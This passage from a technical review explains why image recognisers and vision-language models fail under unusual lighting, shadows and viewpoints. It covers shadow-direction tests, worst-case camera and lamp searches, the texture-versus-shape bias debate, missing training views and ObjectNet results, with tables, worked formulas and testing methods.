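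Many models also tended to give one answer more often than the other when choosing between two pictures. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the picture on the left would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in both orders for 45.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, so its answers did depend on the pictures.

The models could detect a missing shadow. The open models averaged 79.9% when choosing between the correct picture and the one without a shadow. Their difficulty was therefore with the shadow's direction. Prompting them to reason step by step made almost no difference.

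The open models' average on the inference task rose from 35.6% to 58.9% when an image generator drew the missing shadow and the model then read its direction. Morita and colleagues conclude that image generators already have the knowledge that vision-language models lack. However, *Shedding Light* (2026) found that generators tend towards light from the front and perform poorly with light from above, so their knowledge is far from complete.

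### Recognising things under changed light

ShadowBench does not test whether a model can identify the object. A model could name a bicycle correctly without working out where its shadow should fall, so a low score does not show that it fails to recognise objects in shadow. A model that passes could still misname the bicycle when a shadow hides its wheels.

*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tests material matching, which is closer to recognition but still not the same as naming an object. People and 12 open models saw a rendered object and chose which of two others had the same material. When the light differed, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 79.9% of the time and people 77.3%. When the shape differed, the model was right 74.1% of the time and people 83.1%. At least one current model can therefore allow for changed light about as well as people when matching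 materials, even though much larger models fail to infer a shadow's direction.

### Searching near a correct answer

These tests all use conditions that the researchers chose in advance. A worst-case test instead starts with an image that the network names correctly and searches for a small change that causes an error. If the search is unrestricted, though, it may find only strange images that the network had no chance to learn.

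Madan and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the training images. They rendered about half a million images of objects in 11 categories, with 1,000 images per object. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, aim and tilt. Each scene has one to four lamps, and eleven numbers describe each lamp, including its position, size and colour. They drew all these numbers at random from fixed ranges, gave every object the same plain material, and kept the background constant. They trained seven networks on these images and searched for errors only within the same ranges.

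The search starts from the camera settings of a correctly recognised image. It renders a batch of images with slightly different settings and keeps the settings that bring the network closest to an error. The next batch varies these settings, with larger changes in the directions that worked best. The search stops when the network gives a wrong label, or after 15 rounds. A separate search varies the lamp settings in the same way.

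The table shows each network's accuracy on random images, followed by the share of correctly recognised images for which a search found an error. The brackets give the average change in successful searches, as a percentage of the permitted range.

| Network | Accuracy, training objects | Accuracy, new objects | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
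| ResNet18 | 75% | 70% | 71% (1.83%) | 42% (6.52%) |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 70% | 58% (1.79%) | 36% (5.36%) |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 74% | 45% (2.32%) | 40% (7.03%) |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 72% | 53% (2.22%) | 25% (6.72%) |
| ViT | 58% | 59% | 85% (1.34%) | 65% (4.63%) |
| DeiT | 63% | 64% | 85% (1.27%) | 51% (4.54%) |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 65% | 86% (1.22%) | 55% (4.49%) |

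ResNet18 recognised 75% of random images, and the camera search found no error for 29% of those, so only about 22% of all images were both recognised correctly and resistant to the search. For ViT, the figure is about 9%. The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks, which are designed to tolerate an object moving within the picture, did better but still failed often.

Each search rate comes from 20 starting images, with ten repeats. Even if these count as 200 independent searches, the difference between 42% and 36% could easily be due to chance. The difference between 71% and 85% is less likely to be due to chance.

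The effect of a 1.83% change in camera position depends on how close the camera is. The camera could be up to 8 units from the centre in any direction, a range of 16 units, so 1.83% is about 0.3 units. Moving sideways by that much changes the viewing angle by about 4 degrees from a distance of 4 units, but by about 30 degrees from the minimum distance of 0.5 units. The study did not include people, so some of the wrongly labelled images may be hard for anyone to recognise.

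The errors on random images were spread evenly across camera positions, whereas networks trained on ordinary photographs do much worse from some angles than from others. The even spread makes sense because the tested networks had trained on every angle equally often. They still made errors, so varied training views alone do not prevent them.

### Near-perfect accuracy with errors near every point

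The networks in the table were wrong on 18% to 42% of random images of the training objects, so it is not very surprising that a search could find errors near correctly classified images. Madan and colleagues found a more surprising result with much simpler data. Each example was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 in one class and all between 20 and 40 in the other. The networks classified more than 99% of new random examples correctly, but until the training set became very large, the search found an error near almost every one of them.

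A simple classifier shows how both results can be true. Suppose each example has 100 numbers. The classifier multiplies the first 50 by 3 and the other 50 by −1, adds the results, and chooses the higher class if the total exceeds 1,500. Random examples from the lower class have totals that average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 129. A total above 1,500 is more than 11 standard deviations above that average, so random testing would in practice never find an error.

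But if the first 50 numbers are all 10 and the other 50 are all −10, the total is 50 × 3 × 10 + 50 × (−1) × (−10) = 2,000. Every number is within the permitted range, but the classifier is wrong. As with small changes to pixels, only a search is likely to move every number in the direction that favors an error.

More training data eventually helped, but the amount needed rose almost a hundredfold when each example went from 20 numbers to 100. With 500 numbers per example, even 10 million training examples were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to a training set of 100,000 examples did not help.

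Chance also had a large effect. The researchers took one network that had resisted the search after training on 100,000 examples of 20 numbers each, and varied one source of randomness at a time.

| What they changed | Share of examples with an error nearby |
|---|---|
| The random steps of the search | 14% |
| The randomness during training | 22% |
| The training examples | 8% |
| The network's initial weights | 99% |

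A network starts training with random weights. With different starting weights but the same design and training data, the network was almost as easy to fool as most others. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with images, but the result is a reason to test the exact copy of a network that will be used, and to test again after retraining.

### Are the errors close to the true class boundary?

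Madan and colleagues consider whether the network has learned an irregular function, with small pockets of error throughout each class, or a smooth one that switches from one label to the other in slightly the wrong place. They favour the second explanation, which they call the ground-truth boundary theory. According to this theory, when each example consists of many numbers, most examples lie close to the true boundary of their class, so even a small error in the learned boundary leaves misclassified examples near almost all of them.

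The evidence comes from two-dimensional slices through the simple data. In each slice, the correct answers filled one region and the errors formed a connected region beside it, near the edge of the class. This is good evidence against scattered pockets of error.

It is weaker evidence that the true boundary causes the errors. A single random number between −10 and 10 is on average 5 away from the nearer end of the range. With 100 such numbers, the one closest to an end is on average only about 0.1 away, so typical examples are near the edge of their class. But they are far from the other class. Every number would have to rise by at least 10 to reach it, a total distance of at least √(100 × 10²) = 100. A classifier that simply checks whether the average exceeds 15 would never make an error, however many numbers there were. The errors arise because training did not find such a rule.

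The imaginary classifier with weights of 3 and −1 supports this reading. Its function is smooth, and its errors form one connected region at the edge of the class, as in the slices. It makes these errors because its weights are wrong, and training on random examples does not correct them.

Mathematical arguments also support the theory. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a proof by Shafahi and colleagues that, as images gain more pixels, almost every image is either misclassified or very close to one that gets a different label. The proof assumes a limit on how densely the images in a class can be packed into any part of the space of possible images. Real photographs may break this assumption, because almost all random combinations of pixels look like noise. The proof also counts any nearby change of label as a failure, even if the new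 label is correct.

Measurements of real images suggest the opposite. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in four standard collections, the distance between images from different classes was typically 3 to 7 times the size of the changes researchers usually allow an attacker to make. *OCCAM* (2024) measured distances between the features that networks extract from images, and found that the classes in another collection were also well separated. A classifier that resists such attacks is therefore possible in principle. But neither study measured distance in camera or lamp settings, and a small camera movement can change many pixels a great deal, so these results do not settle the question for the rendered objects.

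For those objects, Madan and colleagues could not draw the slices because the boundary between categories such as chair and table is hard to define. Their image results show errors within the training ranges, which both explanations predict. A useful next test would be to render an equal number of random images near each starting image. If these contained errors almost as often as the search found them, the main problem would be the networks' ordinary inaccuracy.

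### When the average matters, and when the worst case does

Suppose a recogniser fails under 1 in 10,000 possible lamp settings. A test with 1,000 random settings has about a 90% chance of finding no errors.

For a shop that photographs its products under varying light, the average error rate matters most. If the shop takes 100,000 pictures a day and the settings vary at random, it can expect about ten errors a day and decide whether that is acceptable. But the average must be measured in the light where the recogniser will be used, because a camera pointed at a low sun every evening will keep taking pictures in the same difficult setting.

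The worst case matters when somebody can choose the light, or when a single error has serious consequences. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of evolutionary search to relight photographs with several imaginary light sources, which caused errors in CLIP and LLaVA-1.6. An image generator did the relighting, so some errors may come from other changes it made to the picture, although the researchers penalised large differences from the original. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), an optimised spotlight in a simulator cut one robot model's success rate from 84.0% to 1.6%.

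## Finding the cause: local detail, and views missing from training

A developer can't tell from an error rate alone which remedy will work, because the same error can have different causes. One common explanation is that recognisers rely on small details and make too little use of how those details fit together. Another is that training photographs show most objects from only a few sides. Both can be true of the same network, but they would cause different errors, so experiments can distinguish them.

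### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the first explanation with pictures whose shape and texture suggest different answers. For example, a program repainted a photograph of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. The researchers made 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks. They counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. With $n_s$ shape answers and $n_t$ texture answers,

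$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

Networks called BagNets made this conclusion plausible. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* explains that a BagNet scores each small patch of an image as evidence for each label, then adds up the scores regardless of where the patches are. With patches only 9 pixels wide, the right label was among a BagNet's top five for 70.0% of ImageNet test photographs. With 33-pixel patches the figure was 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small details are therefore enough to name most ImageNet photographs, and ordinary training does not force a network to learn more.

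The bias also depends on the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%. The retrained network was more accurate under most distortions but less accurate under blur.

### How local matching could cause both failures

A hypothetical extreme case is a recogniser that cuts a picture into nine patches and adds up their evidence for "bus". A patch with a window adds 2 points, a patch with a wheel adds 3, and a blank patch adds nothing.

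| Picture | Score for "bus" |
|---|---|
| Side view with three windows and two wheels | 12 |
| The same nine patches, shuffled | 12 |
| Nine copies of a window | 18 |
| View from above, showing only a blank roof | 0 |

The shuffled patches and the repeated windows cause false recognition, and the view from above causes a miss. A shadow that hides the windows would also lower the score, even if the outline of the bus stayed clear.

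Some real errors are consistent with local matching: the fooling images that repeated one feature, the shuffled tiles that CLIP labelled "human", and the turned stretcher that was labelled "matchstick", possibly because of its legs. These errors do not prove local matching, because nobody varied the parts and the layout separately in the fooling images or the stretcher picture.

### Removing one cue at a time

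Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, replaced the conflict test with a simpler one that measures how much accuracy a recogniser loses when one kind of information is missing. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid of tiles broke up the overall shape, and shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also broke up the shapes of parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced the texture, and converting the photograph to greyscale removed the colour.

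Twenty people and 12 networks named the pictures. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
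| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the 6-by-6 shuffle than from the loss of texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear.

The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so each tile was about 75 pixels wide in the 3-by-3 grid and 37 in the 6-by-6 grid. If ResNet-50 used only 9-pixel patches, as the smallest BagNet does, either shuffle would leave most of those patches intact. Its performance fell sharply between the two grids, which suggests that it needs intact parts several times larger than 9 pixels.

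The newer networks in the table did better, but the improvement did not require a new architecture. Modern training alone raised ResNet-50 from 27.6% to 61.8%, while EfficientNet stayed at 24.0%. Part of the gain may be specific to this test, because modern training often includes pictures with pieces cut out. These pictures resemble shuffled tiles, so the networks may have learned to handle the artificial edges between tiles.

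### Why the two methods disagree

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a recogniser follows when two cues indicate different objects, and the removal test measures whether it can still recognise an object without one of them. A network can therefore look completely biased towards texture in the first test and independent of texture in the second. Suppose a network gets 4 points of evidence from an object's texture and 3 from its shape, and needs 2 points to name the object. When the cues conflict, the network always follows the texture, so its shape bias is zero. But when the texture is removed, the 3 points from shape are still enough, so the network loses no accuracy.

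The cue-conflict pictures also favoured texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, and that the "textures" contained pieces of shape, such as whole clock faces. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the scoring method also affects how much networks appear to rely on shape. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. When they could choose only the test's own categories, the averages were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape made up 16% of the combined shape and texture answers with the first method and 40% with the second, for the same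 networks and pictures.

The removal test is also biased, but in the opposite direction. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network should lose more accuracy when more of a cue is removed, so the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% overstates how much more ResNet-50 depends on shape than on texture.

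Kim and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer. They showed networks pure shapes from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and pure textures from ten others, such as strawberries. Each answer earned $1/r$ points, where $r$ was the correct label's rank among all the network's labels, so a correct label ranked fourth earned 0.25. By this measure, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined shape and texture score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 scored higher on shape than on texture.

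The claim that all convolutional networks have a strong texture bias is therefore out of date, but older or simply trained networks do depend more than people do on local details. Whether to call those details texture or local shape is partly a matter of definition. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that texture can be thought of "as shape at a fine scale".

### Local detail in newer models

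Results from 2026 still conflict, mostly because the models were trained differently. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent vision transformers it tested could separate an object from its background by shape, even when the textures were random. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still classified images mostly by texture on a small cue-conflict test, and training with language made them rely more on shape.

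Vision-language models often struggle with silhouettes. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 of these models on naming 1,160 Pokémon characters, first in full colour and then as solid white silhouettes on black.

| Model | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |

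Baranwal and colleagues' data don't establish their claims that the drop is universal and that a reliance on texture causes it. A silhouette lacks eyes, inner edges and shading as well as texture, so even a model that relied entirely on shape would lose information. Claude Haiku 4.5's score barely dropped, and on a collection of thin objects, 16 open models averaged 47.5% with photographs and 46.5% with silhouettes. The silhouettes were also at most 200 pixels across, which may have hidden fine differences.

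In 79.2% of their errors on silhouettes, the open models named a character from the first and most familiar generation, which made up only 19.6% of the set. The models tended to fall back on common names when the picture contained too little usable information, which a tester could mistake for a failure to see shape.

Relying on local detail can help recognition. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with a version designed to rely more on shape. The shape version gained 3.1 percentage points on sketches but lost 26.5 on dog breeds, which differ largely in their coats. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images relied heavily on texture, while those trained on medical images relied heavily on colour. Testers should therefore use pictures from the recogniser's own field.

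### Testing a recogniser for reliance on local detail

The removal test needs only a recogniser's outputs, so it also works on commercial models. The tester takes pictures that the model names correctly, cuts them into tiles of several sizes, shuffles the tiles, and shows the results to both the model and people. If the model loses much more accuracy than people do, it depends on details that the tiling cut up. If it keeps naming objects that people can no longer recognise, it is not using the layout.

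For a false alarm, such as a face reported in wood grain, the shuffling test also needs the plain-patch and no-picture controls. If the false alarm persists after shuffling but disappears in both controls, local detail is a likely cause.

When a model mislabels a turned object, the tester can cover one part at a time to find the cause. If the label "matchstick" disappears when a grey square hides the stretcher's legs but not when the same square hides the bed, the legs caused the error. Changing the stretcher's colour and surface would then show whether the shape or the texture of the legs was responsible.

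### Why some views are missing

The second explanation is that some views are missing from the training photographs. People usually photograph an object from the side that makes it easiest to recognise, and in enough light to see it, a habit called photographer's bias. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) found this bias in two collections of car photographs, where some camera directions were far more common than others.

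The view photographers prefer depends on the object. According to *OOWL500* (2021), photographs of trees show them from all angles, but photographs of dogs tend to be close-ups of their faces. Objects are also usually near the centre of the frame, so *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) tested whether CLIP models recognise objects less well near the edges.

*Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) connected missing views to errors. Mugs and soap dispensers in ImageNet mostly stand on tables. When the researchers rotated these objects in front of a robot's camera, an ImageNet network failed at regular intervals, each time the object reached a position that is rare in ImageNet. This suggests that the lack of such views in training caused the errors, but those positions might also be harder for any observer.

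*Objaverse* (2022) offers a quick measure of the problem, comparing how often a model recognises an object in a random orientation with how often it succeeds in at least one of 12 random orientations. However, chance alone can produce a large gap. A model that guessed correctly 10% of the time, independently for each picture, would succeed at least once in 12 tries for $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%, of objects. Comparing random views with known upright views avoids this problem.

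### Can a network learn about one class from the others?

Missing views would matter less if networks could transfer what they learn from one kind of object to another. A network trained on images of cups, shoes and toys from every side might learn that rotating an object doesn't change its category, and so recognize buses from angles missing from its training data.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found that networks transfer little of the invariance they learn on common classes to rare ones. They trained classifiers on handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 examples of the most common class and only 5 of the rarest. In one version of the data they rotated every character at random, and in another they varied the brightness of the background. In both versions, the classifiers' answers were much less stable for rare classes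 than for common ones, although the changes were of the same kind for every class. The same pattern appeared when every class had the same number of original characters but the larger classes had more altered copies, so the variety of the copies was the main cause of the difference.

To measure stability, they compared the probabilities $p_j$ that a classifier gives to an image with the probabilities $p'_j$ that it gives to the altered image:

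$$D = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{p'_j}$$

$D$ is zero if the label probabilities do not change. If the probabilities of two labels go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, $D$ is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Averaging $D$ separately for each class shows which classes a recogniser handles least consistently. As with any measure of invariance, the tester must also check accuracy.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, designed a stricter experiment. They rotated each handwritten digit in the MNIST collection to eight evenly spaced angles. The training set included all eight angles for nine of the digits, but left out the upright angle for the remaining one, such as 5. They then tested whether the network recognised an upright 5, and repeated the experiment with each digit in turn.

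A simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all recognised new digits at familiar angles nearly as well as their training digits. All three did far worse on the pose missing from training. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but sampling more angles did, and the networks succeeded once they had seen enough of them.

The test is unfair for two of the ten digits, though, because an upright 9 looks like an upside-down 6. When 9 is the digit with the missing pose, the training set labels that shape only as "6", and no recogniser could be expected to get it right. Not all of the other eight digits have a lookalike of this kind, so this ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

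### Why the missing pose is hard

Perin and Deny explain the result with a theory of very wide networks. As the layers of a network become wider, training it becomes equivalent to a much simpler method, which predicts the label of a new image $x$ from its similarity to each training image $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \, k(x, x_i)$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two images are. Training sets the weights $a_i$ so that $f(x)$ is +1 for every training image in one class and −1 for every training image in the other. The classifier assigns a new image to the first class if $f(x)$ is positive.

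The network's design fixes $k$ before training begins. Learning that a rotated 3 is still a 3 changes the weights, but it cannot make an upright 5 more similar to a tilted 5. The prediction for the missing pose therefore depends on which training images are close to it. An upright 4, for example, may be closer to some other digit than to an upside-down 4.

For two classes with evenly spaced rotations, Perin and Deny derive the exact error. Imagine that the images of the two classes alternate around a ring, each equally similar to its neighbours on either side. A table of all the similarities then has a simple structure, in which every row is the row above shifted by one place. Such a table multiplies any wave around the ring by a number $\lambda$ that depends on how fast the wave varies. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on form the fastest possible wave, whose number is $\lambda_{\text{alt}}$.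 If one image is missing from training, the error in its predicted label is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1/\lambda_{\text{alt}}}{\text{average of } 1/\lambda \text{ over all waves}}$$

For a missing image with the label +1, the prediction is $1 - \varepsilon$, so the network classifies it correctly if the error $\varepsilon$ is less than 1. The error shrinks when the classes are far apart and when the sampled rotations are close together.

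### A small example with two circles

Suppose each class is a circle of points with radius 1, and the two circles face each other like the ends of a drum. Each point stands for one rotation, and the points of one class sit opposite the gaps in the other. Let the similarity of two points at distance $d$ be $e^{-d^2}$. Two points of the same class, separated by an angle $\varphi$, have

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\varphi$$

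and for points of different classes, the squared distance $h^2$ between the circles is added.

With four rotations per class and circles 1 unit apart, a point left out of training is closer to the wrong class. Its nearest neighbours in its own class are 90 degrees away, so $d^2 = 2$ and the similarity is 0.135. Its nearest neighbours in the other class are only 45 degrees round the circle, so $d^2 = 0.586 + 1$ and the similarity is 0.205.

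The full formula agrees. The eight values of $\lambda$ are 1.72, 1.25 (twice), 0.75 (twice), 0.71 (twice) and, for the alternating wave, 0.855. The average of $1/\lambda$ is 1.105 and $1/\lambda_{\text{alt}}$ is 1.169, so $\varepsilon = 1.06$. The prediction is −0.06, which is close to zero but has the wrong sign.

| Rotations per class | Distance between circles | Similarity to nearest point of own class | Similarity to nearest point of other class | Prediction (correct if positive) |
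|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.205 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.010 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.557 | 0.016 | 0.85 |

Moving the circles apart or adding rotations corrects the error because the missing point's nearest neighbours are then in its own class. The method still has not learned that rotation leaves the label unchanged. If the two circles coincide, adding rotations does not help, because the nearest point on either side always belongs to the other class.

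### How far the theory reaches

Real networks are not infinitely wide, and their measure of similarity changes during training, but Perin and Deny found that the theory still predicted the results of ordinary networks on rotated digits fairly well. It worked less well for a convolutional network that averages its last layer over all positions. That network made very small errors on the missing pose, although its design does not build in rotation. They also acknowledge that other networks or datasets, such as ImageNet, might behave differently.

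Their general conclusion, that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their design, is too strong in at least one setting. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on objects described by lists of points in space. After training on a limited number of rotated copies, the transformers could recognise objects rotated further than any in training. Combinations, such as rotating and shifting together, were harder to learn.

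This does not directly contradict the digit experiment, because every class had rotated copies. The input also made the task easier, because attention multiplies pairs of points together, and some products of this kind stay the same when the whole object rotates. The pixels of a photograph lack this property, and a photograph does not show the far side of the object.

With pictures of three-dimensional objects, networks do transfer some of what they learn about one object's orientations to other objects. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 aeroplanes. The networks saw between 10 and 40 of them from all sides and the rest from a narrow range of angles. The more objects they saw from all sides, the better they recognised the others in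 new orientations. But recognition improved mostly for views that looked like a familiar picture rotated flat on the page, and much less for views that revealed new surfaces.

Missing views cannot explain every error either. Madan and colleagues trained networks on evenly spread camera positions and lamp settings, and the networks still failed within those ranges.

### Testing a recogniser for missing views

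The most convincing experiment changes the training data. The developer trains one copy of the network further on photographs from the missing angles and another on the same number of extra photographs from ordinary angles. If only the first copy improves at the missing angles, the lack of those views was a cause. Adding the new views for half the categories and testing the other half shows whether the network transfers what it learns to other categories. The same design works for lighting, using photographs taken under unusual lamps.

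If the developer can read the network's internal features, a check that needs less computation is to train only a simple classifier on those features, leaving the network unchanged. Michalkiewicz and colleagues did this with CLIP. In one collection, accuracy was 89.6% for stable views, 74.0% for rare views and 63.2% for accidental ones. CLIP's features therefore kept much of the information about the object in rare and accidental views, but less than in stable ones. When such a classifier recovers most of the lost accuracy, the problem is mainly in how the recogniser turns features into names.

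People who cannot retrain a model or inspect its features have weaker evidence about why it fails. They can check whether, in pictures taken from below, the model does better on objects often photographed that way, such as aeroplanes, than on objects that rarely are, such as buses. Aeroplanes may also have more distinctive undersides, so the test should include people naming the same pictures for comparison.

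### Matching symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The label stays the same after the picture is cut into tiles and shuffled | Local detail, with little use of layout | Repeat with a plain patch and with no picture |
| A repeated pattern gets a confident label | Local detail | Remove copies of the pattern and see whether confidence falls |
| A turned object gets the name of something that one of its parts resembles | Local detail | Cover that part |
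| Accuracy falls at angles that people rarely photograph | Missing views | Add those views, and compare with adding ordinary ones |
| Rare categories fail after a rotation or a change of brightness that common ones survive | Too little variety in the training images of the rare categories | Measure the change in probabilities for each class |
| The model gives the same answer for a plain patch or no picture | A habit of answering that way, or a language prior | Change the wording and the order of the options |
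| Random noise gets a confident label | Scores that grow away from the training images, and no way to answer "nothing" | Vary the strength of the noise |
| Tiny changes cause errors although training covered the whole range | A learned boundary between classes that is slightly wrong | Compare a search with random changes of the same size |

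## Deciding whether a larger model would be enough

A developer who has found the likely cause of an error may still prefer to buy a larger model rather than repair the current one. A larger model has more weights, but its makers usually also train it on more images and with newer methods. If it makes fewer errors, any of these differences may be the reason. When a buyer is choosing between two sizes of the same model, the larger one may offer little more than extra weights.

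### The progress on ObjectNet

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), a test built to expose errors from unusual views, provides the best evidence that these errors shrink without a special remedy. The researchers asked thousands of people to photograph household objects at home. A phone app specified the room, how to turn the object and whether to photograph it from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees. The researchers collected 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000.

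Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 categories. ResNet-152 correctly named 29% of the objects. Seven people, asked which objects were present, answered correctly about 95% of the time. Barbu and colleagues wrote that the benefits of more data eventually run out, and suggested that larger changes to the networks' design might bring the next big improvement.

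ObjectNet scores then rose quickly, even though the models were not designed specifically to handle rotated objects. OpenAI reported 72.3% for its largest CLIP model in 2021, and Google reported 82.7% for its CoCa model in 2022. OpenAI also compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%, but scored only 32.6% on ObjectNet. CLIP was larger and had also learned from 400 million captioned images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training data.

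ObjectNet is a weaker test of viewpoint than its design suggests. Barbu and colleagues reported that ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by 15 percentage points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But they ranked the conditions separately for each category before averaging, which creates a gap even when the condition has no effect. A category has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If the network had a 29% chance of recognising each photograph regardless of the room, its accuracy in the best and worst of the four rooms would still differ by about 15 points on average, by chance. ObjectNet also contains only movable indoor objects, as *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out, so a high score is little evidence that a network would recognise an overturned bus.

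Ollikka and colleagues' renderings of turned objects are a more direct test, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a point of people on them. More recent models are also much better at combining several views of a scene, and the strongest in *Rotated, but How Far?* rarely failed to detect that an object had turned. Because models are improving so quickly, a developer should try a current one before designing a remedy for an old one.

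### How conditions multiply

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, argue that no dataset can be large enough to cover the conditions in which an object may appear, because each additional factor multiplies the number of possible images. Suppose a picture depends on six factors: the camera's direction, height and distance, the lamp's direction and brightness, and the background. If each has ten possible values, one object has a million possible images. Two more such factors make it 100 million. Yuille and Liu's own example has 13 factors with 1,000 values each, which gives 10³⁹ images of a single object.

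The largest datasets are big enough for the smaller count. If 3.6 billion photographs covered 1,000 kinds of object evenly, each kind would have 3.6 million, more than enough for every combination of six factors. Those 3.6 million could cover at most 3.6% of the combinations of eight factors. Real photographs cover far fewer because people keep photographing objects from the same views. Yuille and Liu describe a sofa detector whose average precision fell from 1.0 to 0.1 when the camera rose by 30 degrees.

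Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees about a billion images a year, a negligible share of the 10³⁹ combinations, yet people recognise objects in new conditions. The number of combinations therefore rules out learning by covering them all, but it does not rule out learning from a small share of them. Yuille and Liu also accept that the problem may not arise where conditions vary little, as in medical scans. The same may be true of a camera fixed above a factory belt under constant lighting.

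### If a network can learn the factors separately

A network needs far fewer examples if it can learn what each factor does and then combine the effects. With six factors that each take ten values, covering every combination requires a million images. Starting from one reference image and changing one factor at a time requires only 6 × 9 = 54 more, or 55 in total. Yuille and Liu call it an open question whether deep networks can learn to separate visual properties in this way.

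Later experiments suggest that networks partly do this. In most of the networks that Abbas and Deny tested, turning and shrinking an object caused errors roughly independently. Networks also have to apply what they learn about a factor such as rotation to new categories, but they did so poorly or only partly in the experiments with rotated digits and aeroplanes.

Errors also accumulate when the factors are independent. A network that keeps 90% of its accuracy after a change in any one factor keeps 0.9⁶, or about 53%, after all six change. To keep 90% after all six, it must keep about 98.3% after each single change.

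Some factors cannot be learned entirely separately. For example, turning an object changes its shading in a way that depends on where the lamp is. The argument from multiplying conditions therefore still holds in a weaker form. A network doesn't need to see every combination, but it must either see enough combinations of interacting factors or learn the rule that connects them. Adding weights alone doesn't provide the missing images or the rule, although it may help the network learn the rule from the images it has.

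### Separating size from training

Networks trained on very large image collections can still fail on turned objects. SWAG, the best of the five classifiers tested on turned objects, had learned from 3.6 billion images, yet it scored only 82% even on the turned pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had named correctly. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that training set size made no difference, but their evidence is limited. They compared only five classifiers, all large, and all five had further training on ImageNet, which may have narrowed what they could recognise.

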